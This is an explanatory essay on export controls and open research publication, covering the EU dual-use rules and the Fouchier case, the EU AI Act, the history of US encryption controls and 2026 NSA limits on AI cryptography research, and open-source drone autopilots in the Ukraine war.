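The European Commission suggests judging whether research is basic by using technology readiness levels, a nine-step scale that NASA devised to describe how mature a technology is. Results from levels 1 and 2 generally count as basic research, levels 3 and 4 need a case-by-case decision, and anything higher does not qualify. The formation theorem would be at level 1 or 2, a demonstration in an indoor flight arena at about level 4, and a flight through a real forest at level 5 or above. Company funding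 is also a sign, though not a decisive one, that research is not basic.

An intention to publish makes no difference. Under the guidance, releasing listed technology without a licence could itself break the law. This is the stricter answer to a question the ITAR leave open about posting missile drawings. But a researcher who later reuses information that someone else released illegally is not at fault under the guidance. The State Department's 2015 proposal would have been harsher on people who knew about the original breach.

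In one of the Commission's examples, an article for an American journal contains technology for a listed signal analyser. A general EU authorisation allows exports of this technology to the United States, but the author cannot rely on it because they know the journal will have readers elsewhere. The author should ask the national authority whether cutting the controlled passages or limiting access to them would be enough. If not, the author should apply for an individual licence. The Commission expects that usually only small parts of a paper will be controlled.

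The EU is less strict than the United States about foreign researchers' access to controlled technology. If a visiting researcher reads controlled technology on an EU campus, no export takes place until the visitor takes it home. A student like Roth's could therefore have read dual-use reports without an export licence while in Rotterdam. The EU separately controls technical assistance, including training given to visitors, if it could contribute to weapons of mass destruction or to military use in a country under an arms embargo.

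National practice varies within the EU. *The EU Research Security Initiative* (Héau, 2025) found that member states disagree about cloud storage and how to control training, and that a licensing decision can take from several days to several months. AI researchers have little awareness of security risks, and Héau suspects that they know even less about export rules. In October 2025, the industry association DIGITALEUROPE still considered the definition of "export" ambiguous (*Proposed guidelines on export controls for intangible technology transfers*).

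### The Fouchier case

The best-known dispute over these exemptions concerned bird flu. In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, announced that his team had altered the H5N1 virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, whose respiratory systems resemble ours. The US National Institutes of Health had funded the work, and the team wanted to publish it in the American journal *Science*. An American biosecurity board first recommended leaving out some of the methods, then in March 2012 approved a revised version, with a third of its members opposed.

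H5N1 was on the EU's dual-use list, so the Dutch government treated sending the manuscript to *Science* as an export of listed technology. Enemark (2017) writes in *Influenza Virus Research and Eu Export Regulations* that no European government had previously required a licence for a journal submission. The maximum penalty for sending the manuscript without one was six years in prison or a fine of €78,000. Officials saw an export licence as the only instrument available, according to a timeline from UNODA (2021), the United Nations disarmament office.

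Fouchier argued that the work was basic research and at first refused to apply for an export licence. "We do not want to create a precedent here," he said (CIDRAP News, *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study*). After a closed meeting of officials and experts in The Hague, he applied under protest. The government granted the licence on 27 April 2012 (letter to parliament, Tweede Kamer, *Vogelpestcrisis (Aviaire influenza)*, 2012).

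The paper appeared on 22 June, seven weeks after a similar study by Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group, which had not needed a Dutch licence. In a letter of complaint, the European Society for Virology (ESV, 2015) linked the later date to the licence. But the licence was granted before Kawaoka's paper was published, so it can explain only part of the gap. The American review had already delayed both papers for months.

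Erasmus challenged the licence requirement in court. On 20 September 2013 the district court in Haarlem rejected both of Fouchier's arguments:

- **Public domain:** Fouchier's lawyer argued that the methods were already well known. The court found that the study went beyond them by identifying the particular genetic changes needed. It took the willingness of *Science* to publish the paper as a sign that the results were new.
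- **Basic scientific research:** The court held that making the virus airborne was "a practical goal", in the words of CIDRAP News' *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings*. It added that researchers cannot decide for themselves whether their work is basic, since this would undermine the state's duty under a UN Security Council resolution to stop the spread of biological weapons.

In 2015 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal annulled the judgment without deciding whether the research was basic. Fouchier had asked for a licence and received it, so he had suffered no damage and had no remaining grounds to sue. The appeal court held that the district court should not have ruled on the matter.

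The ruling set aside the judgment against Fouchier, but the government told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that the export control system remained intact. Koos van der Bruggen, a Dutch biosecurity researcher, gave the common view in Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015) that scientists still had to ask for a licence and that anyone who objected should go to court before applying. A researcher who applies and gets the licence loses the right to sue, while one who publishes without applying risks prosecution.

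### An applied robotics paper

Suppose a Dutch university joins the forest project and its engineers design part of the swarm controller, which contains listed dual-use technology. The Ohio group can send its unpublished results to the Netherlands without a licence, but the Dutch engineers may need one to send their section back, because they know the paper will reach readers everywhere.

The Haarlem judgment has no legal force, but under its reasoning a result new enough for a journal is probably too new to be in the public domain, so robotics researchers would have to show that their work was basic. This is difficult because robotics papers open with practical uses, such as inspecting bridges or finding lost hikers. Fouchier had the same problem when he called his study basic research while pointing to its practical value for surveillance and vaccines, which van der Bruggen thought "not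 so coherent".

Another court might be more lenient with a forestry drone, since the duty to stop biological weapons would not apply. But the engineers' best defence is probably that their paper contains nothing "required" for a listed item. They can argue this technical point line by line, whereas they would probably lose a dispute over whether a forest flight is basic research.

Enemark objected that the Dutch government could only allow full publication or block it, and proposed licences for sending sensitive findings to named scientists. The Commission later suggested restricting access to the controlled passages, which would partly do this. Restricted access suits a virology method that a few hundred specialists need better than it suits robot code that is valuable because anyone can run it.

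### Britain, Australia and China

| | Who applies | What needs a licence | New research results |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | The exporter, to the Export Control Joint Unit | Listed technology leaving the country | Exempt if basic research |
| Australia | The supplier, to the Defence Department | Listed technology sent abroad or, since 2024, supplied to some foreigners in Australia | The 2024 offences do not cover fundamental research, including applied work |
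| China | The exporter, to the commerce authorities | Technology on the dual-use or restricted lists | The 2020 export law has no research exemption |

Britain kept the EU's older dual-use regulation after Brexit, which the Dutch government had applied to Fouchier. The list that the European Commission (2020) issued just before Britain left the single market contains the same two research exemptions, and it also appears on the British government's legislation website. A British roboticist therefore faces much the same questions as a Dutch one. Many foreign researchers in sensitive subjects also need clearance under a separate British programme, the Academic Technology Approval Scheme, before they can start work.

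Australia moved towards the American model with its Defence Trade Controls Amendment Act 2024. The act created an offence much like the deemed export rule, with exceptions for people from Britain, the United States and a list of other countries. It also excepted fundamental research, whether basic or applied, if the researchers intend to disclose the results or would ordinarily publish them. Only restrictions connected with defence or security remove this exception, so a company's commercial veto over a paper is less likely to do so than in the United States. Under a separate rule, Australians need approval to publish listed military technology, but can generally publish dual-use technology unless the defence minister forbids it.

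China, which is not a Wassenaar member, has two overlapping export control systems. In August 2020, while the US government was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok, China added personalised recommendation algorithms to its list of restricted technologies. A company that wants to sell such an algorithm abroad needs permission before serious negotiations begin and a licence before the transfer. The rules governing the list define a technology export as a transfer through trade, investment or economic and technical cooperation, which fits selling an algorithm much better than publishing a journal article.

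China's Export Control Law, in force since December 2020, covers technical data and applies when Chinese citizens or organisations supply controlled items to foreigners. The law itself contains no research exemption, so a Chinese author whose paper touched on a listed technology would have to look for one in the lists and notices issued under it. In practice, Chinese laboratories publish a great deal, including open-weight models.

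### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, regulates AI systems released or used in the EU, not exports from it. It can therefore apply to the Ohio group if the group's software is available there, even when no export rule does. Providers of "high-risk" systems have the heaviest duties. They must manage risks throughout a system's life, document their data, and ensure accuracy and security. High-risk systems include safety components of machinery, so a program that stops a farm robot from hitting people might qualify.

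Article 2(6) of the act exempts AI systems and models that people develop and put into service solely for scientific research. Article 2(8) exempts research and development before a system goes on the market, but not tests in real-world conditions. In a paper first circulated in 2025, Wernick and Meding (2026), in *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms*, argue that publishing a model can end both exemptions:

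1. Under the act, a product can be "on the market" even if it is free.
2. Uploading a model to a public site such as GitHub or Hugging Face supplies it to others.
3. Article 2(6) mentions putting a system into service but not placing it on the market, and Article 2(8) stops applying once the system is on the market.
4. A researcher who uploads a model with a paper may therefore become a provider, with fines of up to €15 million for breaking the high-risk rules.

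A separate exemption for open-source software does not cover high-risk systems, and it frees open general-purpose models, such as large language models, from only some duties.

The main contrary reading relies on the act's definition of making something available on the market, which requires a "commercial activity". EU guidance on product law does not treat occasional supplies by charities or hobbyists as commercial, and a university that posts a model alongside a paper looks similar. Wernick and Meding reply that the act also protects fundamental rights and covers public authorities, so "commercial" must be read broadly. Their argument shows that a public body can be a provider, but not that every free upload is commercial. The contrary reading seems the better one for a university laboratory, but it is weaker for a company's research unit, whose free models may help sell its other products.

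Wernick and Meding consider research organisations an unlikely target for enforcement. They worry more that cautious university lawyers will stop researchers from publishing models at all. Researchers can reduce the risk by releasing only the model weights, because the high-risk duties apply to systems, and adding a user interface can turn a model into a system. They can also label the release as being for research only, though a general-purpose model with that limit would no longer qualify as open source under the act. In its "Digital Omnibus" proposal of late 2025, the Commission accepted that the research exemptions need guidance, but it saw medical AI as the urgent case.

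## Cryptography: from arms licences to published code

For more than twenty years, American cryptographers worried, as some European AI researchers do now, that posting code might break the law. Cryptography is the study of how to keep messages secret and confirm who sent them. Until the end of 1996, the US government kept most encryption software on the Munitions List, so putting a program online could count as exporting arms without a licence. Today anyone can publish nearly any encryption source code without asking permission. In late 2026, however, the National Security Agency (NSA), the American code-breaking service, began asking AI companies to stop some cryptography research.

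### The letter of 1977

Encryption scrambles a message with a key, a secret number that the recipient needs to unscramble it. Governments had most of the expertise until 1976, when Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford described public-key cryptography. It lets two people who have never met agree on a secret key over a tapped line. A year later Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT devised RSA, a practical public-key system still widely used.

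In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, which was about to hold a symposium at Cornell with papers on cryptography. He warned that the ITAR covered cryptography, and that sending such papers abroad or presenting them to foreigners could require a licence. He wrote as a private member of the institute and did not mention that he worked for the NSA. Journalists at *Science* soon discovered the connection, and the agency said that he had acted alone.

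The letter had an effect even though nobody was prosecuted. MIT held back copies of the RSA paper for some months while its lawyers considered the risk. At Cornell, Hellman presented work by two graduate students, Ralph Merkle and Stephen Pohlig, because Stanford's lawyers thought a professor would be easier to defend than a student.

In May 1978 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel told the president's science adviser that the ITAR was unconstitutional insofar as it required permission to disclose cryptographic ideas developed by private researchers, but the rules stayed in place.

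### The review scheme of 1981

Bobby Inman, who ran the NSA before moving to the CIA, feared that open papers would help foreign governments choose better ciphers or show them how American code-breakers worked. Inman called for talks with academics. In 1980 the American Council on Education set up the Public Cryptography Study Group, with members from the main mathematics, computing and engineering societies and the NSA's general counsel. The group considered a law that would let the agency block publication, but in February 1981 it proposed a voluntary scheme:

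1. The NSA would tell researchers which kinds of paper it wanted to see.
2. Authors who were willing would send it their manuscripts before publication.
3. The agency would review them promptly and explain any changes it wanted, as far as secrecy allowed.
4. If the author disagreed, a committee of five would give an opinion. The NSA's director would choose two members, and the president's science adviser would choose three from a list by the National Academy of Sciences.
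5. The author and publisher would make the final decision.

One member, the computer scientist George Davida, dissented. In 1978 the government had placed a secrecy order on his patent application for a cipher device, but withdrew it after protests. He argued that even voluntary restraints would damage research and that the NSA had not shown they were needed.

The NSA put the scheme into practice, but the scheme had little effect. Many cryptographers never sent in a paper, and the agency seldom asked for changes to those it received. Its requests had more influence on companies. In 1989 Merkle, by then at Xerox, wrote a paper on two new ciphers. Xerox showed it to the NSA, which asked the company not to publish it. Xerox, which did a lot of business with the government, complied. A reviewer then gave a copy to John Gilmore, a programmer and activist, who posted it on the internet.

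### Weak keys for export

In the early 1990s encryption spread from specialised machines to ordinary software, which remained on the Munitions List. American companies wanted to sell it abroad. In 1992 the government agreed to approve mass-market products quickly if they used certain ciphers with keys of no more than 40 bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper has to try:

40-bit key: 2^40, or about 1.1 trillion possibilities

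128-bit key: 2^128, or about 3.4 × 10^38 possibilities

Browser makers therefore offered a strong version at home and a weak "export-grade" version abroad.

The government also tried to keep its own access to strong encryption. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper Chip, a hardware system for which government agencies would hold the keys. The computer scientist Matt Blaze found a serious flaw in it, and the administration eventually abandoned the project (Castro, 2026, *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*).

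Anyone, meanwhile, could legally export printed code. Federal prosecutors spent three years investigating Phil Zimmermann, whose email encryption program PGP had spread abroad over the internet, and dropped the case in 1996 without charges. By then, MIT Press had published PGP's source code as a book. Volunteers in Europe later scanned a printed copy of a newer version and rebuilt the program.

### When source code is speech

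Phil Karn, an engineer, challenged this difference in court. In 1994 he asked the State Department about *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier that prints the source code of several ciphers. The department replied that the book was in the public domain. Karn then asked about a floppy disk containing the same code, and the department classified the disk as a defence article. It reasoned that each program on the disk was in its own file, so a user could easily turn it into working software.

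Karn, Daniel Bernstein and Peter Junger each sued under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. The courts had to decide whether source code was speech, and then which legal test applied to the controls.

One test comes from *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), a case about a man who burned his draft card. It applies when the government regulates what an act does and limits expression only incidentally. The government wins if it is pursuing an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and restricts no more speech than necessary.

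Courts apply the stricter test to prior restraints, which are rules that make people get permission before they speak. American courts distrust these more than punishment after publication, since an official can silence someone by delaying a reply, and the public never learns what it missed. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court held that such a scheme is allowed only with safeguards. The censor must decide within a short, fixed period, go to court to make a ban last, and bear the burden of proof there. The court must rule promptly.

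In *Karn v. Department of State* (1996), a federal district judge in Washington applied the *O'Brien* test. The judge assumed without deciding that the source code was speech, but held that the government was controlling the disk because it could encrypt messages, not because of any idea in it. The judge also refused to review whether the disk belonged on the Munitions List. An appeals court sent the case back in 1997, after the rules had changed, and the case never produced a final ruling on the First Amendment.

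Bernstein, then a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, had more success in court. Bernstein had written an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper describing it. *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) reports that the State Department at first refused permission to share either. The district court held that source code was speech and that the licensing scheme was an unconstitutional prior restraint. In late 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's list, and the court reached the same conclusion about the EAR.

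A Ninth Circuit panel agreed by two votes to one in May 1999. It reasoned that "cryptographers use source code to express their scientific ideas", much as economists use graphs. The government argued that it was regulating only what the code did. The panel rejected this because people write source code partly for other people to read, and expressive text does not lose First Amendment protection because it also has a practical use. The panel expressly declined to decide whether object code is protected too.

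The panel then applied the stricter test. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they judged an export would harm national security or foreign policy, which gave them almost unlimited discretion. They had no firm deadline for a final decision, and applicants could not challenge a refusal in court. The dissenting judge thought source code was mainly a tool for controlling computers, and that the few people who used it to communicate should bring their own cases rather than have the whole scheme struck down.

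The *Bernstein* opinion is no longer law. In September 1999 the Ninth Circuit agreed to rehear the case with more judges and withdrew the panel's opinion. The government changed its rules before the rehearing. The case went back to the district court, which dismissed it in 2003.

Junger taught a course on computers and the law at Case Western Reserve University in Ohio and wanted to post encryption programs on a website for students. In 1997 the Commerce Department told him that he could export a printed textbook chapter containing code, but that he needed a licence to export most of the programs in electronic form. The district court ruled for the government because it considered source code more functional than expressive.

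The Sixth Circuit reversed that decision in *Junger v. Daley* in April 2000. It held that the First Amendment protects source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming. But it favoured the more lenient test for code that also performs a function, and said national security might justify controls. It sent the case back to the district court to consider the new regulations, without deciding whether licensing was a prior restraint.

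*Junger* is therefore good authority that source code can be speech, but no appeals court decision still in force has struck down the licensing of encryption code. Rozenshtein, a law professor, argues that the popular slogan "code is speech" overstates even the withdrawn opinion. On Rozenshtein's account, *Bernstein* showed only that something can be both code and speech, and a court must still ask whether the government is regulating the expression or the function. Rozenshtein cites an objection by the legal scholar Orin Kerr to the reasoning in *Junger*: a padlock is the best way to explain how that padlock works, but selling one is not a speech. (Rozenshtein's main concern is whether the weights of AI models are speech, which is a separate dispute.)

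### The reform of 2000 and today's rule

The Commerce Department issued its new rules in January 2000. American companies had complained for years that foreign rivals were selling strong encryption while they could not, and several bills in Congress would have loosened the controls. The new rules let companies sell retail products with keys of any length to most customers abroad after a single technical review. Anyone could post publicly available source code without a review, as long as they emailed the government a copy or the web address.

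The lawsuits probably contributed to the reform, since the government faced a rehearing in a court where it had already lost. Commercial pressure was at least as important, because the reform went further than the litigation. Bernstein's case concerned the publication of source code, but the reform also relaxed controls on compiled products, which no appeals court had ruled to be speech.

The rule for published code has become simpler since then. In 2021 the Commerce Department dropped the email requirement for most encryption source code. Under section 742.15 of the EAR, the position is now roughly this:

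- **Source code that uses standard cryptography** is outside the EAR once it is publicly available. No notice is necessary.
- **Source code that uses non-standard cryptography** is also outside the EAR once public, but the publisher must email the Commerce Department and the NSA. Cryptography is non-standard if it relies on secret or unpublished methods that no recognised standards body has approved.
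- **Object code** is outside the EAR if it is publicly available and the matching source code meets these conditions.

The Ohio group can therefore publish its drone software online, with a standard encryption library protecting the radio link, without notifying anyone. If a student has invented a new cipher for the link, the group should send the notification email when it posts the code. The EAR still cover encryption products whose makers do not publish the code, although licence exceptions allow most ordinary sales.

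### What export-grade encryption cost

The weak ciphers stayed in use after the rules that had required them ended. Web servers and browsers agree on an encryption method at the start of each connection, and many servers kept the old export-grade options to stay compatible with old software. In 2015 researchers announced two attacks that could force a modern connection to use one of these options without the user noticing.

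FREAK, which researchers disclosed in March, exploited 512-bit RSA keys, the old export limit. RSA keys have to be much longer than those of other ciphers to give the same protection. Scans by the University of Michigan found that 36.7 percent of web servers with browser-trusted certificates were vulnerable, along with 9.6 percent of the million most popular domains. The NSA's public website was among those that still accepted the weak keys.

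Logjam, disclosed in May, affected a weakened form of the key exchange that Diffie and Hellman invented. The researchers found the vulnerability in 8.4 percent of the top million domains, 3.4 percent of all sites with trusted certificates and about 15 percent of the mail servers that offered encryption.

These figures measure how many servers were exposed, and nobody knows how many people lost data. The export rules were also not the only cause. FREAK needed both a bug in the user's browser and a server that still accepted the old options, which operators had had fifteen years to switch off. But those options existed only because of export policy, so the exposure was a real harm of the controls. The benefits are much harder to weigh, because any foreign messages that the NSA could read because of weak keys are presumably still secret.

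### Files that print a gun

The argument over code and function came up again in a dispute about firearms. In May 2013 a Texas organisation called Defense Distributed posted files for a 3D-printable plastic pistol. The State Department told it to take them down while officials decided whether the files were technical data under the ITAR. The group complied, but people had already downloaded the files about 100,000 times.

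Defense Distributed sued in 2015, relying on the same First Amendment arguments as the cryptographers. In 2016 the Fifth Circuit refused to suspend the controls while the case continued. It reasoned that the group could publish later if it won, but if the government won, nobody could undo the harm from files that had already spread worldwide. The court did not decide whether the files were speech. One judge dissented, calling the State Department's action a prior restraint.

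In 2018 the Trump administration settled with the group and agreed to let it publish. Several states sued to stop this, and a federal judge in Seattle blocked the permission, then set it aside in 2019 because the State Department had not followed the proper procedures. In January 2020 the federal government moved most non-military guns from the Munitions List to the Commerce list. This would normally have removed the files from export control once they were published, since the EAR does not cover published technology. The Commerce Department therefore added an exception to section 734.7, which keeps software or technology under the EAR if someone posts it online in a form that a 3D printer or computer-controlled machine tool can use directly to make a firearm, or its frame or receiver.

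The states considered this too weak and won an order blocking the transfer of the files. In April 2021 the Ninth Circuit overturned the order, holding that Congress had barred courts from reviewing such decisions. The transfer then took effect, and the exception was still in section 734.7 in August 2026. New Jersey also has a 2018 law against distributing such files to people who are not registered or licensed gun makers. Defense Distributed challenged that law too, and courts in Texas and New Jersey spent years passing the litigation between them.

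The exception depends on what a file can do, as the judge's ruling in *Karn* did. An engineer can publish a textbook on gun design, or drawings that a machinist would have to interpret, but needs to check whether a licence is required before posting a file that a 3D printer can use directly. This restriction is narrower than the old encryption rules, which required a licence for readable source code. Extending the exception to robotics would be difficult, because nearly all useful robot code is ready to run.

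### The pauses of 2026

Encryption depends on mathematical problems that nobody can solve quickly, such as finding the two large prime numbers behind an RSA key. A large quantum computer could solve that problem, so standards bodies have adopted "post-quantum" methods that use different mathematics, much of it based on grids of points called lattices. In 2026 AI models began to find weaknesses in both the older and the post-quantum methods.

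On 30 November Anthropic announced that its unreleased models had found a theoretical attack on post-quantum standards. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) report in *The world is not ending* that independent cryptographers said the attack was not practical. Anthropic published the work after sharing the findings privately, as Knodel (2026) notes in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*.

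Other results remain secret. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the affected systems. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had received a briefing, advised people to assume that they included "anything that uses RSA or Elliptic Curve cryptography", in a post reproduced in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026). That would include most of the web. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) reported for Axios that the companies had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

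By then, according to a New York Times report of 3 December, the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team in close contact with the agency (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). VandeHei was unsure whether every lab had complied. On 6 December, two unnamed sources told Reuters that all three labs, including Google, had complied, in a story Geo News published as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). One said that Anthropic had been waiting since October, and both said that Google's work had almost stopped in November.

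The same sources described three rules that the NSA was considering and had shared with the companies:

- People in the AI industry would need a government security clearance for sensitive cryptography work.
- Companies would have to limit their customers' ability to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms.
- The NSA would get a first look at any significant code-breaking results.

Reuters could not determine whether these would be formal requirements, or who would enforce them.

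The NSA did not respond to Reuters. The closest thing to an official reply was a statement that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, issued alongside the companies' own. He called cooperation between the companies and the government "essential" to national security, but the passages that Caputo and colleagues quote do not mention a pause. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said more directly on a podcast that the government was right to decide how such work happens and who sees it.

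### The agency's case and the critics'

The NSA has not argued for the pause in public, but its warnings and officials' comments to reporters make much of its case clear. VandeHei reported that intelligence officials fear China could steal the companies' work and use it to break encryption. In the advisory that Tsai quotes, the NSA also warned that adversaries are already storing encrypted messages to read later. A leaked method would therefore do lasting damage, because a bank that replaced its encryption still could not protect messages that had already been copied. Moving to post-quantum systems takes time, and even Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish their move only in the first half of 2027.

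Critics answer that the mathematics is available to everyone. Christopher Soghoian, a cybersecurity expert, told Reuters that foreign AI companies would do the work that American ones could not. By some estimates, Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones, and one Reuters source said the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months. Goldwasser (2026) argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* that attempts to break cryptography make it stronger. Anthropic and OpenAI cite Goldwasser, a Turing Award winner, for the view that slowing legitimate research will not keep adversaries from making the same discoveries.

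Castro, who works at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, also cites the NSA's record. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 revealed that the agency had secretly influenced a federal standard for generating keys, which the standards body later withdrew. Castro's examples are most relevant to the proposed first look, because the NSA both protects American systems and breaks into foreign ones, so it has some reason to keep quiet about a flaw it learns of before anyone else. In this case, though, the NSA told the public to upgrade sooner than the companies had expected, according to VandeHei.

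The agency's case is strongest for methods that already exist, because someone could steal them and defenders can replace a weak system without knowing exactly how to break it. Knodel makes the related point that responsible communication sometimes means waiting. The case for stopping the search is weaker. The companies found these weaknesses by testing their models, and their findings led to the government's warning. If they had stopped earlier, defenders would have had less time, and any foreign group also looking would still have had a chance to find the flaws first.

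Outsiders cannot settle this while the findings are secret. In *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that the national strategy consists of the pause and "a series of cryptic announcements about unknown breakthroughs".

### From the scheme of 1981 to a first look

The NSA's requests are voluntary so far, as they were in 1981, but they go further in most respects:

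| | 1981 scheme | 2026 requests and proposals |
|---|---|---|
| What the agency sees or limits | Finished manuscripts | Research itself, and significant findings |
| Who is affected | Any author willing to take part | Three AI companies so far, and perhaps their staff and customers |
| Disagreements | A committee of five advises | No procedure reported |
| Final decision | The author and publisher | Not settled |

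An AI company would also find a request harder to refuse than a professor did. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models and sometimes delays their release, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. A company in that position has good reason to agree, as Xerox did in 1989.

Current export rules would give the NSA little power to stop a company that refused. An unclassified paper about a weakness would fall outside the EAR once published, because the encryption exception in section 734.7 applies only to software. The Munitions List still covers code-breaking systems for military or intelligence use, but it does not obviously cover a theorem from a commercial laboratory.

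A binding rule would bring back the questions from the 1990s. A company that only had to show its findings to the NSA could still publish them, but a requirement to wait for approval would look much more like a prior restraint. Companies could cite the Justice Department's 1978 advice and the reasoning in *Bernstein* against it, though neither would bind a court. The government would reply that a working attack on the world's encryption is far more dangerous than Snuffle. A court might well accept that and still insist on deadlines and judicial review.

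Foreign staff would be affected first. One of the Reuters sources said that some non-American cryptographers might lose access to their own work if the government classified it. Even without classification, results that a company withholds lose the fundamental research exclusion, so showing them to a foreign colleague in San Francisco could require a licence.

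## Drones: open autopilots and published flight research

Small drones are a better test case for open publication than cryptography, because the war in Ukraine has shown how armies use published code. Hobbyists and researchers began giving away complete control systems for drones in the late 2000s, and both Russia and Ukraine now use them in weapons.

### What an open autopilot does

An autopilot is the software on a drone's flight computer that keeps the drone steady and, in more advanced versions, flies it to a destination. The best-known open autopilots are ArduPilot, PX4 and Betaflight.

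According to PX4's documentation, its flight software has the usual layers for state estimation, navigation and low-level control. Finally, a mixer turns a command such as "turn right" into a separate command for each motor.

A general robotics layer, called middleware, connects these parts to the sensors, the radio and each other. Engineers can replace one part without rewriting the rest and test the flight code on a desktop computer with a simulated vehicle. The same code also steers boats, ground vehicles and submarines. These features make PX4 equally convenient for a student who wants to try a better estimator and a company that wants to add a weapon's guidance system.

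ArduPilot does a similar job but has a separate program for each kind of vehicle, all built on shared libraries. Betaflight does less and is mainly used on first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers by watching live video from an onboard camera. It keeps the drone stable while the pilot does the planning, although a recent release can also hold position and altitude.

Chris Anderson, a former editor of *Wired*, launched ArduPilot from a basement in about 2007. It now has both volunteer and paid developers. Lorenz Meier started PX4 as a student in Zurich. Its permissive licence lets companies keep their own versions private. The Dronecode Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, holds the PX4 trademarks so that no single company controls the project. The Linux Foundation's *Drone & Flight Controller Firmware* counts 9,901 contributors to PX4 from 994 organisations. Volunteers maintain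 Betaflight.

### Why the code is outside the EAR

All three projects put their source code on public websites, where anyone can download it, change it and pass it on. The code therefore counts as published under section 734.7 of the EAR, even if one of the Commerce Department's entries for drone software would otherwise cover it. The EAR do not require a licence for an Iranian student in Ohio to work on the code or for an American to upload an improvement.

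Export controls can still apply to what people build from the code, including a company's private version of the software. An American volunteer who helped a foreign army fit ArduPilot to a military drone might also be providing a defence service. It is unsettled whether developers need approval to publish code that meets the Munitions List's definition of swarming.

The exclusion applies only if nobody restricts the code's further dissemination. If a project allowed downloads but tried to keep its code from the Russian army by forbidding users to pass it to anyone in Russia, the code might no longer count as published and could come back under export control.

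### Both sides in Ukraine

Most of the drones that Russia and Ukraine use against each other rely on open-source software, according to *How software modifications affects drone warfare*, a Royal Swedish Academy of War Sciences article by a master sergeant in the Swedish Armed Forces. They usually combine Betaflight with ELRS, a separate open-source radio link for the pilot's commands.

The article describes a Russian group that began by collecting donations for troops. In 2024 the group released a version of ELRS modified to resist Ukrainian jamming, and it also develops a version of Betaflight. It updated its software monthly or every two weeks, apparently in response to reports from the front. One change kept a drone's motors running after it lost the pilot's signal, but also stopped pilots from switching the motors off, which led to some injuries. The author knew of at least 25 Russian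 versions, about four of which received regular updates in 2025.

Armies also use closed software. Ukrainian forces fly large numbers of Mavics, consumer drones from the Chinese company DJI, whose technology they cannot influence. Until recently, most FPV drones controlled their motors with BLHeli_32, closed software from a Norwegian company. The company withdrew it, citing illegal use, including for warfare, by sanctioned countries such as Russia, according to Hackaday's *The End Of BLHeli_32*. The software had been used in the war even though its source code was secret. An open alternative, AM32, was already available.

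The main military advantage of open code was therefore that soldiers and volunteers could change it. This helped both sides, and it matters a great deal when an enemy changes its jamming every few weeks.

### The airfield attack of June 2025

ArduPilot's most famous military use was on 1 June 2025, when Ukraine's security service attacked Russian bombers and other aircraft. The operation targeted five airbases deep inside Russia, but the strike on one failed because the munitions exploded on the way, according to Janes' *Operation Spiderweb* (2025).

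Chatham House's *Ukraine’s Operation Spider’s Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025) says that ArduPilot handled navigation and let the drones continue along their paths autonomously. It also cites reports that Ukraine had trained AI software on old aircraft in museums to find the planes' weak spots, but cautions that the full details were not yet known.

Estimates of the damage fell over time. Hamill's *Battlefield vibe coding and the open source future of drone warfare* (2025) reports that President Zelensky suggested a figure of up to 40 bombers, while the United States estimated that the drones hit about 20 aircraft and destroyed 10. The German Marshall Fund's *Caught in the Spider’s Web* also puts the number destroyed or damaged at roughly 20.

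404 Media's *Ukraine's Massive Drone Attack Was Powered by Open Source Software* quotes ArduPilot co-creator Anderson's reaction to the software's use in the attack: "That's ArduPilot, launched from my basement 18 years ago. Crazy." Another co-creator, Jason Short, posted, "I just wanted to make flying robots."

Although anyone could have downloaded the same autopilot, very few organisations could have carried out the rest of the operation. The 117 drones could each fly little more than ten kilometres, according to Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies. Ukraine therefore had to smuggle them into Russia, assemble them there and have unwitting truck drivers take them close to the bases. Hamill puts the planning at 18 months.

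### The projects' rules on weapons

ArduPilot's developers had tried to avoid supporting its use in war. The code of conduct that ArduPilot (2018) adopted after a vote bars developers from knowingly supporting the weaponisation of systems that use the software. They may not modify the code for that purpose, or knowingly design, test or use armed systems that run it. These rules apply even when developers are not representing the project, and maintainers can reject contributions or ban people who break them. ArduPilot has since extended the rule to AI coding assistants, which must never generate code that supports weapons.

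The developers also refuse to give military advice. In the project's forum thread *Does anyone know how well ArduPilot stands up against EW?*, a user asked how well the software resists jamming. One reply said that the project did not involve itself in any war and would not discuss military matters. The user doubted that the Russians would "struggle with the moral dilemma". In another thread, *To what extent is this ecosystem used in military cases?*, a user was troubled by images of military drones, especially in the Middle East, that used hardware and software from the ArduPilot community. A member of the development team called this regrettable.

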